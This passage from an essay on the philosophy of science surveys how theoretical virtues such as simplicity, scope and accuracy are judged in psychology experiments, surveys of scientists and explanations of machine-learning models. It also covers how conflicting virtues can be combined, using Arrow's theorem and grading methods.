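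Compact proofs do best of the four methods. Suppose a network takes two whole numbers below 100. We could find its exact accuracy by running it on all 10,000 pairs, but this uses no understanding of the network. If we know how the network works, we may be able to prove nearly the same figure with far less computation. The computation saved measures how much the explanation simplifies, and the closeness of the guaranteed figure to the true one measures how accurate the explanation is. The comparison with the other three methods is slightly uneven, though, because compact proofs test explanations that researchers have found in some other way.

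Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not just count virtues, because a complete record of every calculation a network performs is causal, accurate, precise, consistent and refutable but does not help anyone understand the network. They therefore give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. Counting would also credit a method twice for the same fit if it had a mark each for accuracy, descriptiveness and co-explanation, because the logarithm of accuracy is the sum of the other two. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also treat power and unification as signs of truth, but they do not argue that high-precision hypotheses are true more often, and Bayes' rule alone does not show this.

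Zukerman, who considers explanations of a single output, reaches nearly opposite verdicts on several virtues.

| Virtue | Zukerman: explaining one output | Ayonrinde and Jaburi: explaining the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Causal adequacy | does not apply | required |
| Refutability | does not apply | required |
| Fruitfulness | applies at most to the procedure that generates explanations | among the three most important |
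| Simplicity | fewer requirements than a rival | among the three most important |
| Fit with other beliefs | required, but an explanation may report that the model contradicts them | part of the prior |

Part of the disagreement comes from the purpose of the explanations. Zukerman treats an explanation as something said to a user, and links several virtues to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation, such as giving no more information than necessary. The disagreement also comes from the kind of model being explained. Zukerman's examples are regression models and decision trees, whose rules a programmer can read directly. A programmer who reads them correctly has little left to discover and makes few predictions that could prove wrong. Nobody can read the workings of a large neural network this way, so an account of its mechanism is a hypothesis that researchers need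 some way to test.

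## What experiments and surveys show people prefer

Philosophers usually defend a virtue by citing episodes from the history of science. Psychologists, and lately some philosophers, have gathered other kinds of evidence by asking people to choose between explanations, surveying scientists and searching published papers. These studies cannot show that a preference is justified, but a few have found that a preference led people to choose an explanation that was probably false.

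### One disease or two

Explanations with fewer causes are often more probable, so it is hard to tell whether people like them for their simplicity or for their probability. In 1993 the psychologists Read and Marcus-Newhall described a woman who was tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. People rated pregnancy as a better explanation than a combination of mononucleosis, having stopped exercising and a virus. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, points out that people may have been thinking only of probability. If each of the four conditions has a probability of 0.1 and they are independent, pregnancy has a probability of 0.1 and the other three together have a probability of only 0.001.

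Lombrozo invented diseases so that she could tell participants how common each one was. The participants, students at an elite university, imagined being a doctor on a planet with 750 aliens. One alien has sore "minttels" and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease always causes only sore minttels, and a Humel infection always causes only spots. Nothing else causes either symptom. The students chose the explanation they found most satisfying.

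In the first experiment, with 48 students, one group was not told how common the diseases were, and 96 per cent of that group chose Tritchet's syndrome alone. When those who chose it were asked why, 17 per cent mentioned simplicity, 39 per cent said that one disease was enough to account for both symptoms, and 39 per cent said that it was more likely. The last answer is reasonable if one assumes that the three diseases are about equally common.

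The second experiment removed that assumption. All 144 students read that 50 aliens had Tritchet's syndrome, and each read one of eight pairs of figures for the other two diseases. If 250 of 750 aliens have Morad's disease, 220 have a Humel infection, and the diseases are independent, then about 73 aliens have both (750 × 250/750 × 220/750). Having both is therefore more probable than having Tritchet's syndrome, by odds of about three to two. In a third experiment, 108 students saw slides of individual aliens testing positive or negative instead of reading the figures. The table gives five of the eight cases.

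| Odds of one disease to two | Aliens expected to have both other diseases | Share choosing one disease if choices matched the odds | Share who chose it from written figures | Share who chose it after the slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:1 | 3 | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| 9:10 | 56 | 47% | 89% | 59% |
| 2:3 | 73 | 40% | 61% | not tried |
| 1:2 | 100 | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| 1:10 | 504 | 9% | 39% | 41% |

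The students responded to the figures, but they favoured the single disease at almost every step. Lombrozo fitted a curve to the choices and estimated that, for students who read the figures, two diseases had to be about four times as probable as one before the group was evenly divided (the plausible range runs from 2.3 to 6). After the slides the bias was smaller, a little over two to one.

The estimate assumes that the share of a group choosing an explanation reflects how probable the group thinks it is. A student who always chose the more probable explanation would never pick Tritchet's syndrome once the odds turned against it, so the figure of four may be an average of some students who multiplied the probabilities and others who ignored them. The groups were also small. The 39 per cent in the last row is seven students out of 18. Poor arithmetic does not seem to explain the preference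 for one disease, because 69 per cent of the students solved a similar multiplication problem on the next page, and they were hardly more likely than the rest to choose two diseases.

Lombrozo also used the slides to test the students' memory. When two diseases were twice as probable as one, students who chose the single disease estimated that 19 per cent of the aliens had it. Those who chose two diseases estimated 8 per cent, and the true figure was about 7. When two diseases were ten times as probable, the gap was wider (29 per cent against 10) but could have been due to chance. Students who chose the single disease when it was a likely explanation did not exaggerate its frequency. Lombrozo infers that choosing the single disease distorted the students' memory, rather than distorted memory leading them to choose it.

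In the last experiment, Lombrozo told one group that about 73 aliens had both of the other diseases. Only 17 per cent of that group chose the single disease, compared with 61 per cent of the earlier group with the same odds. When she instead left out the number and asked for the "most likely" explanation rather than the most satisfying one, the share was 46 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. In a 1994 study by David Lagnado, 20 graduate students in computer science also followed the probabilities when he stated them. Lombrozo concludes that people use simplicity to estimate probabilities when nobody supplies them.

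Her odds are generous to the students who chose one disease, because she took "the alien has Tritchet's syndrome" to leave open whether it also had something else. In the most lopsided case, 610 of the 750 aliens had one of the two other diseases and 620 had the second. We should expect fewer than two aliens to have Tritchet's syndrome alone, and about 470 to have both of the other diseases without Tritchet's. If a student meant that the alien had only Tritchet's syndrome, the two-disease explanation was about 290 times as likely.

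Neuroscience News reports a more recent study in which the psychologist Vrantsidis again found that people typically favour a one-cause explanation even when two causes may be more accurate. Vrantsidis advises people to consider causes that an explanation treats as absent or does not mention. In the alien example, "only Tritchet's" seems to assume little, but it denies the presence of two very common diseases. Sober's distinction between silence and denial helps avoid this mistake.

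### Children and a toy

In *Occam's Rattle*, Bonawitz and Lombrozo (2012) turned the task into a game for children of about four and five. A toy had a light and a fan. Dropping a red chip into the toy's bin turned on the light, a green chip turned on the fan, and a blue chip turned on both. The experimenter put a known number of chips in a bag, knocked the bag over as if by accident, and said that one or two chips might have fallen into the bin. Both the light and the fan came on, and the child had to say what had fallen in.

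When the bag held one blue chip, three red and three green, a blue chip was exactly as probable as a red and a green together. With 18 red and 18 green, the pair was six times as probable. The researchers compared 64 children with 64 adults, with 16 children and 16 adults for each set of chips.

| Odds of blue to red and green | Children: blue | Children: red and green | Children: other | Adults: blue | Adults: red and green |
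|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| 1:2 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| 1:4 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| 1:6 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 15 |

More children chose two chips as the odds of that answer rose, but five of the 16 still said "blue" when the odds were six to one against it. Bonawitz and Lombrozo conclude that children are sensitive to both simplicity and probability. The first row is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Eight children gave the simplest answer and only one gave its main rival, but the other seven gave answers such as a blue and a red chip, which includes a chip that isn't needed. Those seven showed no preference for simplicity.

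A second experiment, with 40 children, addressed other doubts by using chip colours that did not match the parts of the toy and replacing the tipping bag with a mechanical claw, which the children had learned was equally likely to pick up one chip or two. At even odds, ten of 20 children named the single chip, five named the pair and five said something else. When the odds were six to one against the single chip, six named it and 13 named the pair. The effect was fragile, though. Each child did the task twice with different odds, and more than half repeated their first answer.

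The adults followed probability alone, unlike Lombrozo's students. Bonawitz and Lombrozo suggest that the adults could work out which combination was more probable, and that people rely on simplicity only when they have no better guide. If so, the children and adults played this game differently because the adults were better at working out probabilities, and an adult facing an unfamiliar problem may reason much like a four-year-old with the toy.

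Even at that age, children seem to treat completeness, meaning that an explanation accounts for everything observed, as a minimum requirement. In the first experiment, only four of the 64 answers left the light or the fan unexplained.

### When people want more causes

Outside the laboratory, people often like complicated explanations. Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues (2017) asked people to rate explanations from online sources, including a forum where users explain things as if to a five-year-old. Some of the virtues philosophers list predicted high ratings, but simplicity did not. People preferred explanations that cited more causal mechanisms. Zemla and colleagues suggest that people want enough causes to make the effect seem inevitable.

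The structure of the problem explains part of the contrast. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, Liquin and Lombrozo gave 544 adults one simple and one complex explanation. People favored the simple one most strongly when one or two causes had to explain two separate effects, as with the aliens. They favored it modestly when there was one effect and the complex explanation's two causes were sufficient only together. When each of the two causes would have been sufficient by itself, people preferred the complex explanation.

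A second cause can be attractive because it makes the outcome less surprising. Suppose a plant dies in a cold, dry week. Drought alone would kill it with a probability of 0.6, and so would frost alone. If they act independently, both together would kill it with a probability of 0.84 (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). In the alien task, a second disease could not make the symptoms less surprising, because Tritchet's syndrome already guaranteed both.

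The longer explanation makes the death less surprising, but whether it is more probable also depends on how often frost comes in a dry week. If half of dry weeks bring frost, "drought and frost" is more probable than "drought without frost" by a ratio of 0.84 to 0.6. If only one in ten does, it is less probable, by about 0.08 to 0.54. So a person who always prefers the explanation with more causes will be right about some plants and wrong about others, as will a person who always prefers fewer.

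Samuel Johnson, J. J. Valenti and Frank Keil (2019) argue that people use rules of thumb to balance an explanation's prior probability against its fit to the evidence, taking simplicity as a sign of a high prior and complexity as a sign of a good fit. They found that people prefer simple explanations more strongly when causes always produce their effects than when causes only sometimes do, and more strongly for physical systems than for social ones. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) say that study provides direct evidence that people give simple explanations higher priors. They also mention some evidence that people use simplicity to judge likelihoods, meaning how well explanations fit the evidence, so people may not separate the roles of simplicity and complexity as neatly as Johnson and colleagues propose.

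Everyday explanations are mostly about things with many partial causes, such as a war, a friend's bad mood or a rise in prices. Johnson and colleagues' results suggest that people expect complexity there, and Lange reported the same expectation among sociologists and anthropologists. The tasks also differ, since a student diagnosing an alien is choosing between rival claims about what happened, whereas a forum reader may already accept an answer's claims and want to learn more from it. Longer answers also tend to contain more detail and look more expert, and these qualities are hard to separate from the number of causes in explanations that weren't written for an experiment.

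How simple an explanation is also depends on which causes we count. Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, distinguish the number of causes an explanation cites from the number it leaves unexplained. In their example, Chris is exhausted and losing weight. Chronic fatigue syndrome would explain both symptoms, as would insomnia together with a poor appetite. If we add that depression caused the insomnia and the poor appetite, the second explanation cites three causes but leaves only the depression unexplained.

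| Explanation | Causes cited | Causes left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| chronic fatigue syndrome | 1 | 1 |
| insomnia and poor appetite | 2 | 2 |
| depression, which caused insomnia and poor appetite | 3 | 1 |

Across four experiments, Pacer and Lombrozo found that people prefer explanations with fewer unexplained causes, rather than fewer causes overall. Adding a cause that is itself explained, such as depression, makes an explanation longer but no less simple by this measure. This removes an apparent conflict between simplicity and explanatory depth, since tracing causes further back often adds causes while reducing the number left unexplained. It may also account for some of people's liking for complexity in everyday explanations, because a chain of five mechanisms has only one unexplained cause, the first.

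### Predictions that nobody has checked

Scope appears on nearly every philosopher's list, and people prefer explanations that cover more of what they have observed, but they seem to treat unobserved effects differently. An explanation's latent scope is the set of effects it predicts that nobody has yet checked. Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer (2010), in *Harry Potter and the sorcerer's scope*, found that people preferred explanations with narrow latent scope. In the first set of experiments, people judged these explanations both more satisfying and more likely. The preference persisted when the researchers told people how common each cause was.

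Suppose two equally common diseases both always cause a fever, and one also always raises the level of a chemical in the blood. A patient has a fever, and nobody has tested the blood. The two diseases remain equally probable, because both would cause the fever and the chemical's level is unknown. People nevertheless tend to choose the disease that causes only the fever.

In *Latent scope bias in categorization*, Sussman, Khemlani and Oppenheimer found the same tendency when people sort things into categories. Given incomplete information about an item, people put it in the category that implies fewer unseen features, whether the task used words or pictures. Young children show the bias too, but strong evidence that the broader cause is more common can override it.

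Stephan (2023), in *Revisiting the narrow latent scope bias*, argues that people's preference for explanations that predict fewer unobserved effects is often sensible. In six experiments with 2,200 participants, he found that the preference depended on the wording of the question and on how easily someone would have noticed the unobserved effect if it had been there. He found fallacies in only a fraction of cases.

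His point is clearer if we replace the blood chemical with a bright red rash. A doctor's notes mention a fever but not a rash. If the doctor would have recorded a rash seven times out of ten, the probability that the notes omit it is 0.3 if the patient has the disease that causes a rash, and 1 if the patient has the disease that does not. The second disease is now 77 per cent probable (1 / 1.3), so it is reasonable to prefer it. People may apply this habit to the blood test, where the missing result is not evidence for either disease.

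Khemlani, Johnson and colleagues (2024) replied in *The latent scope bias* that the bias is robust and replicable. The two sides disagree more about why people make these choices than about whether they do. Experiments come closest to isolating a mistake when they tell participants plainly that nobody has looked for the predicted effect, and participants believe it.

*From Probability to Consilience* suggests that people can also treat unification as a vice. Suppose Lois painted her nails in the shower, either because she was afraid of spilling polish on an antique bathroom rug or because she is obsessive-compulsive. The second explanation would connect this act with many others, most of which the listener has never seen. But the example is not a clean test, because the rug explains why she chose the shower, whereas the diagnosis could explain almost any odd behaviour equally well. A listener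 could prefer the rug explanation because it fits the facts better, without counting unification against the diagnosis.

If the bias against explanations with unchecked predictions is real, it conflicts with what scientists want from a theory. An unchecked prediction gives researchers something to test, and a successful test adds to the theory's durability. Someone who rejected every explanation with unchecked predictions would have rejected general relativity in 1916 because it predicted gravitational waves.

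### Good explanations and changes of belief

Philosophers disagree about whether people ought to give the best explanation more probability than Bayes' rule assigns it. In 2015 Igor Douven and Jonah Schupbach asked whether people in fact do something like this. In a task that tests the question, an experimenter might toss a coin to choose between two urns, the first holding 30 black balls and 10 white ones and the second holding 15 black and 25 white. If the first ball drawn is black, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first urn from 0.5 to 0.67. Participants can also say how well each urn would explain the draw.

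In three experiments, Douven and Schupbach found that these judgements of explanatory quality, combined with Bayes' rule, predicted people's changing beliefs better than Bayes' rule alone. This does not show that good explanations make people more confident, because someone who already thinks the first urn more probable may rate it as a better explanation for that reason. It also does not support Douven's argument that the bonus is rational, since people depart from Bayes' rule in many ways that nobody defends.

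### What scientists say they prefer

Schindler (2022), in *Theoretical Virtues*, surveyed natural scientists, social scientists and philosophers about the virtues and found that the three groups ranked them in very similar orders. Schindler takes this to mean that theory choice is much more determinate than philosophers have sometimes suggested. But a group can have a clear average order even when its members disagree, and a ranking of accuracy above simplicity, for example, does not show how much accuracy a scientist would give up for a large gain in simplicity.

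Social scientists in particular regarded simplicity as an epistemic virtue, one that bears on truth, while philosophers did not. This is a little surprising, because Lange's example of people who distrust simple hypotheses came from the social sciences. The two findings are compatible if the respondents had different kinds of simplicity in mind, such as few parameters in a statistical model and a single cause for a social event.

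All three groups preferred syntactic parsimony (few and concise principles) to ontological parsimony (few kinds of entity). Newton's law with the extra planet Vulcan is syntactically more parsimonious, while Hall's altered law without the planet is ontologically more parsimonious, so on this criterion most respondents would presumably have favored Vulcan. This preference also limits what we can learn from the alien disease experiments, because they count causes, which is close to ontological parsimony, the kind that scientists say they value less.

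Schindler's 2021 preprint of the paper summarized the results somewhat differently. It reported some evidence that scientists in general regard simplicity as epistemic, whereas in the published summary this claim is mainly about social scientists. It also reported that all three groups regard unification as epistemic and independent of simplicity. The respondents, including the philosophers, would therefore be closer to Myrvold on unification than to van Fraassen and Zukerman, who count it as pragmatic.

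A survey also records only what scientists say about theory choice in general, which may differ from what they do with a particular theory.

### Virtue words in published papers

In *Theoretical Virtues in Scientific Practice*, Mizrahi (2022) studied how often scientists mention seven theoretical virtues. He listed words for each virtue, such as "simple", "parsimony" and "elegant" for simplicity. On 3 December 2019, he searched JSTOR, an archive of academic publications, in nine scientific subjects and counted the publications in which one of these words appeared within ten words of "theory", "hypothesis" or "model".

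The table shows the most frequent virtue in each subject. The percentages are shares of the publications that contain the word in the column heading.

| Subject | Near "theory" | Near "hypothesis" | Near "model" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | simplicity, 19% | simplicity, 7% | simplicity, 26% |
| Chemistry | simplicity, 10% | consistency, 3% | simplicity, 21% |
| Astronomy | simplicity, 6% | consistency, 6% | accuracy, 23% |
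| Biological sciences | simplicity, 3% | consistency, 9% | simplicity, 12% |
| Botany | simplicity and consistency, 2% | consistency, 8% | accuracy, 8% |
| Ecology and evolution | simplicity and consistency, 3% | consistency, 9% | accuracy, 17% |
| Psychology | consistency, 6% | consistency, 11% | accuracy, 11% |
| Sociology | consistency, 3% | consistency, 8% | simplicity and accuracy, 6% |
| Anthropology | simplicity, 2% | simplicity, 3% | simplicity, 5% |

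No virtue reached 30 per cent anywhere, and scientists hardly ever used words for fruitfulness, though most philosophers' lists include it. Mizrahi thinks philosophers should reconsider the importance they give to some virtues. He also suggests that scientists may want different things from hypotheses, theories and models, so philosophers should not use "hypothesis" and "theory" interchangeably.

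The counts are weak evidence, partly because authors don't always use virtue words as praise. In one of Mizrahi's own examples, an astronomer says that the simplest hypothesis about certain radio sources fails, and the search counts this as an appeal to simplicity. In another, a warning that any fit between theory and data may be luck counts as an appeal to accuracy. The search also counts "simply" and "simplified" as appeals to simplicity, though an author who calls a model simplified may be apologizing for it.

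Consistency is probably the most misleading entry. Scientists often write that their results are consistent with a hypothesis, meaning that the evidence agrees with it. Philosophers would call that accuracy, or empirical fit, and would reserve "consistency" for agreement within a theory or between theories. This phrase might account for most of the high figures for consistency in the "hypothesis" column, and so for much of the apparent difference between hypotheses and theories.

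Mizrahi acknowledges that his search may also miss appeals to virtues, because authors may use synonyms he did not include and scientists may be guided by virtues they never name in print. Most papers report a test or a measurement and do not compare theories, so we should expect a low percentage even if virtues are decisive whenever scientists have to choose between theories.

The archive also covered the sciences unevenly, with about 1.3 million publications in the biological sciences, 5,493 in physics and 761 in chemistry. Of the chemistry publications, 101 contained "hypothesis", so the 3 per cent for consistency is about three papers. The difference between simplicity and consistency in chemistry could easily be due to chance.

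Still, the counts and the survey both show at least that scientists, especially physicists, use the term "simplicity" in their own work, and that it is not just something philosophers attribute to them.

### Explanations of a statistical model

In *Generating Simple, Conservative and Unifying Explanations for Logistic Regression Models*, Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2024) compared three virtues by generating three kinds of explanation for such models' predictions and asking users to judge them. A logistic regression model gives each feature of a case a weight, adds up the weights and turns the total into a probability, for instance that a car is acceptable to a buyer.

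- A simple explanation is concise. It might say that the car is acceptable because it has four doors and a large boot.
- A conservative explanation deals with whatever makes the prediction surprising. It might add that the car is expensive to maintain, but that the other features carry more weight.
- A unifying explanation adds how many of the cars with those features the model accepts.

Users liked the conservative and unifying explanations equally. They considered the two largely equivalent in completeness, in helping people understand the system, and in encouraging people to act on the prediction. They rated both above the simple explanation. Their judgements also depended on whether the model's prediction agreed with their own estimate and whether the explanation mentioned the features they expected.

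This resembles what Zemla and colleagues found for everyday explanations. Users were not choosing between rival accounts of why the model accepted the car, and the unifying and conservative explanations both gave them more information than the simple one. Users may have welcomed any extra information, so the study does not establish that people value unification or conservativeness as such. A better test would include an explanation of equal length with some other addition, such as another feature that also favoured the car.

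The users' reaction to disagreement is close to a test of how well an explanation fits their other beliefs, but it creates a problem for using ratings to choose explanations. An accurate explanation of a bad model will often conflict with what users believe, and they may rate the explanation lower because of the model's faults.

### Tested and untested classes

Researchers have studied simplicity far more than any other virtue and have barely studied some of the classes that philosophers propose. The table sorts the results by Zukerman's five classes.

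| Class | Results that bear on it | Little or no evidence from these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | scientists often use accuracy words when they write about models | depth, causal adequacy and refutability as reasons for choosing |
| Coherential | users rate conservative explanations above simple ones, and respond to conflict with their own estimates | internal consistency; absence of ad hoc hypotheses |
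| Aesthetic | people favour fewer unexplained causes when probabilities are unclear; scientists prefer concise principles to few entities | beauty; modesty |
| Coverage | children and adults want every observed effect explained; users like unifying explanations of one kind of model; people tend to avoid unchecked predictions | consilience; importance |
| Diachronic | scientists seldom use words for fruitfulness in print | lay people's judgements of durability, fruitfulness or applicability |

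The gap in research on evidential virtues is partly deliberate. To see what else people care about, Lombrozo and the researchers who followed her used explanations that fit the observations equally well. A study of accuracy itself would have to make the better-fitting explanation worse in some other way, such as by adding a cause, and vary how much worse it is.

People's preferences for virtues of the same class differ most clearly in the coverage class. People want an explanation to cover everything they have observed, but they are wary of one that also covers things they have not observed. Zukerman puts both demands in one class and defines scope by the second. Zukerman also reports that only two studies, one of them by Maruf and colleagues, had examined unification or any other coverage virtue in explanations of machine-learning models.

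Diachronic virtues are harder to study in a laboratory because participants who are new to an explanation have not seen it pass or fail any tests. Experimenters could instead describe the theory's history. Two groups could read about the same theory and evidence, but one would be told that the theory came before half of the evidence, and the other that it came after all of it. If the first group trusted the theory more, that would suggest people share Whewell's respect for successful predictions, though it would not show that philosophers who doubt the value of prediction are wrong.

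None of these studies tests whether the classes match how people judge theories. To test that, researchers would have to measure how much each person cares about many virtues, and see whether people who care about one virtue in a class also care about the others. The closest evidence comes from Schindler's preprint, which reports that scientists and philosophers regard unifying power as independent of simplicity. This is mild evidence against Keas, who puts the two in one class because he thinks they are closely connected, and for Zukerman, who separates them.

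## When virtues conflict

Kuhn gave two reasons why people can agree on a list of virtues and still choose different theories. The criteria are imprecise, so people apply them differently to the same theory. They also conflict, and people who apply them in the same way may still weigh them differently. This can happen even when people rank the virtues in much the same order, as the groups in Schindler's survey did.

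In Kuhn's example from chemistry, accuracy favored different theories depending on which facts were considered. Lavoisier's oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances before and after a reaction, which the phlogiston theory had hardly attempted. But the phlogiston theory, unlike the oxygen theory, could explain why metals resemble each other much more than their ores do. A chemist who wanted the more accurate theory had to decide which facts mattered more, and Kuhn thought chemists could reasonably disagree about that.

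Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, argues that imprecision is a problem of weights. If "simplicity" covers both the mathematics a theory needs and the labour of calculating with it, we can split it into two unambiguous criteria, but we then have one more weight to settle. That seems right in principle. In practice, people often fail to notice that they are using a word in different senses, so they argue about which theory is simpler when they disagree about which kind of simplicity matters.

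### When one theory is best on every virtue

Weights make no difference if one theory beats its rivals on every virtue. In *Kuhnian theory-choice, the GWS model, and the neutral current*, Schindler (2013) argues that this happened in physics in the early 1970s. A model by Sheldon Glashow, Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam treats electromagnetism and the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay, as parts of one interaction. The model predicted weak neutral currents, in which a neutrino bounces off another particle and remains a neutrino.

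*How the first neutral-current experiments ended* (Galison 1983) reports that physicists at the time had little reason to expect neutral currents, and that several experiments suggested they were rare or absent. Experimenters made little effort to test the model until theorists proved it renormalizable, meaning that physicists can remove the infinite quantities that arise in its calculations. In 1973 a team at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, reported neutral currents, but for a while a team in the United States seemed to find none. Schindler thinks this evidence was not compelling, and that physicists chose the model because it had greater virtues than its competitors.

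The discovery clearly mattered too, since most physicists accepted neutral currents within months of the CERN report. Schindler's claim is most plausible as an explanation of why a disputed result was enough to persuade them.

*Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* argues that scientists with very different priorities will agree when one theory has every virtue to a higher degree than its rivals. Its examples include Darwin's theory against creationism and Newton's physics against Descartes's. The Newton example is doubtful, since Descartes's whirling fluid explained why the planets all orbit in the same direction, and gravity alone did not.

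If a list of virtues is long enough, it may be impossible for one theory to be better than its rival on all of them. For example, a theory that includes all of its rival's claims and adds others may have wider scope, but it is less modest.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked how a society could combine its members' rankings of several options into one overall ranking. Okasha applies his result to science by replacing the voters with virtues and the options with theories. Arrow's four conditions then become:

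- **Any rankings:** the rule must produce an overall ranking however the theories rank on each virtue.
- **Unanimity:** if one theory beats another on every virtue, it must rank higher overall.
- **No dictator:** no single virtue may settle every comparison regardless of the others.
- **Independence:** the overall order of two theories must depend only on how those two compare on each virtue, and not on any third theory.

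The overall ranking must also be consistent, so that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Arrow proved that no rule meets all these conditions when there are three or more options.

Majority rule, for example, can fail to give a consistent ranking. Suppose three theories rank like this:

| Virtue | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
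| Scope | C | A | B |

Suppose theory A beats theory B on accuracy and scope, B beats theory C on accuracy and simplicity, and C beats A on simplicity and scope. Under majority rule, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no theory is best. Scientists who compared the theories two at a time would end up with whichever they considered last. If they began with A and B, for example, they would keep A and then drop it for C.

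We can avoid such cycles by awarding two points for first place on each virtue, one for second and none for third, but this rule violates independence. Suppose A beats B on three of five virtues, so A wins when they are the only candidates. Somebody then proposes C, which is worse than B on every virtue but better than A on the two where B beats A. B now wins by seven points to six, although A still beats B on the same three virtues.

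| Virtues | Order without C | Order with C | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three virtues | A, B | A, B, C | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two virtues | B, A | B, C, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B now wins. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, calls this sort of reversal odd, since a scientist who preferred one theory would switch to another merely because a colleague mentioned a weaker third. But C shows that there is room between B and A on two virtues, so B's lead on them may be large. *Arrow's theorem and theory choice* (2014) agrees with Okasha that Arrow's result comes from a problem with information, but denies that the problem lies in what we feed into the rule. The problem may instead lie in the independence condition, which makes us ignore information like this.

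Kuhn thought that there are many acceptable ways to combine the virtues and no way to single one out. Okasha points out that Arrow's result implies instead that there are no acceptable ways, if Arrow's conditions apply to science.

### Ways out of the theorem

The theorem does not apply to a choice between two theories, and most of Kuhn's examples are such choices. Okasha replies that scientists often have more than two options. If two quantities rise and fall together, for instance, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or something else may cause both.

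Some philosophers would accept accuracy as a "dictator", with the other virtues only breaking ties. Okasha objects that a theory that fits the data slightly better may only be overfitting them. We would also need to decide which of the other virtues to use first to break ties.

The philosopher Michael Morreau rejects the demand that a rule for choosing between theories handle any possible rankings of them. Okasha (2015) explains the argument in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*. A voter could have had different preferences, but if one theory is simpler than another by a given measure, it could not have been less simple. Only some virtues, such as accuracy, could have ranked the theories differently, since the data might have been different. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* reports that Okasha accepted this as a fair criticism.

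Fixing some rankings makes room for a rule. Suppose that A, B and C must rank as in the table on simplicity and scope, but could rank in any order on accuracy. A rule that always puts A last and lets accuracy decide between B and C would meet Arrow's other three conditions. But the rule is silly, because it would put A last even if A were by far the most accurate. Boyer-Kassem replies to Morreau that scientists need one rule for many different sets of theories. If the rule has to treat all theories alike, it cannot single out A, and another set of theories may rank in any order. Morreau's argument therefore defeats the proof that choosing is impossible for a particular set of theories, but it does not supply a sensible rule.

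### Using more than rankings

Okasha's preferred solution comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who suggested using more information than rankings contain. Bayes' rule does this. Suppose theory A has a prior of 0.6 and theory B has 0.4, and their likelihoods are 0.20 and 0.25. The products are 0.12 and 0.10, so A is more probable. If B's likelihood were 0.50, its product would be 0.20 and B would be more probable. The rankings are the same in both cases, because A has the higher prior and B the higher likelihood, but the larger gap between the likelihoods changes the result. Akaike's criterion also uses the actual numbers.

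Even if we can measure each virtue, we still need a way to compare a gain in one with a loss in another. Suppose we measure a theory's scope by the number of kinds of fact it explains, and its accuracy by 1 divided by its typical error. Theory A explains 12 kinds of fact with a typical error of 0.02°, and theory B explains 8 with a typical error of 0.01°.

| | Theory A | Theory B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
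| Scope | 12 | 8 | A |
| Accuracy, error in degrees | 50 | 100 | B |
| Accuracy, error in minutes of arc | 0.83 | 1.67 | B |
| Scope + accuracy, using degrees | 62 | 108 | B |
| Scope + accuracy, using minutes | 12.8 | 9.7 | A |
| Scope × accuracy, using degrees | 600 | 800 | B |
| Scope × accuracy, using minutes | 10 | 13.3 | B |

If we add the scores, the winner depends on the unit we use for angles, which has nothing to do with the theories. Multiplying the scores avoids this problem because it compares percentage differences. B is 100 per cent more accurate and has only a third less scope, so it wins. Okasha notes that percentage comparisons are enough to escape Arrow's result, as long as no score is negative.

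They do not determine a single rule, though. If we gave scope more weight by squaring it before we multiply, A would win by 7,200 to 6,400 in degrees, and it would also win in minutes. We would then avoid Arrow's problem but face Kuhn's again, as Okasha says often happens. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga argues that scientists can seldom make even these comparisons. Okasha agrees that such comparisons are possible only in some cases, and doubts that we can do more than rank theories when we compare their fruitfulness.

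Grades are a compromise between rankings and measurements. In *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts*, Gaertner and Wüthrich turn verdicts on each virtue into scores, and show that their rule meets versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to scores. Boyer-Kassem objects that the points we assign to grades are arbitrary. In Boyer-Kassem's example, an astronomer around 1600 gives these grades:

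| | Ptolemy | Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good | Good |
| Consistency with other theories | Good | Bad |
| Simplicity | Fair | Very Good |

If Very Good is worth 7 points, Good 5, Fair 3 and Bad 0, Ptolemy wins 13 to 12. If Very Good is worth 9 instead, Copernicus wins 14 to 13.

Boyer-Kassem recommends a method called Majority Judgment, which needs no points. We sort each theory's grades from best to worst and compare the middle ones. Here both are Good, so we compare the grades on either side, which are Good and Fair for Ptolemy and Very Good and Bad for Copernicus. Neither pair is better on both grades, so the theory whose grades are closer together wins, which is Ptolemy's. If the astronomer counts simplicity twice, Copernicus wins, because his two middle grades are now Very Good and Good while Ptolemy's are Good and Fair.

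The method limits the effect of a single mistaken grade, but each scientist still chooses the grades and weights, so two astronomers who use it can disagree, as Kuhn expected. The preference for theories whose grades are closer together is also open to question, since someone might reasonably prefer a theory that is outstanding in one respect and poor in another.

### Counting one merit twice

A list can also give a virtue extra weight without anyone intending it. If two items on the list measure the same thing, adding up the scores counts that thing twice. Suppose two theories receive these marks out of ten:

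| | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6 | 8 |
| Simplicity | 9 | 4 |
| Unification | 5 | 7 |

The totals depend on how we divide the list:

| How we count | Theory A | Theory B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate virtues | 20 | 19 | A |
| Unification listed three times, as "unification", "scope" and "consilience" | 30 | 33 | B |
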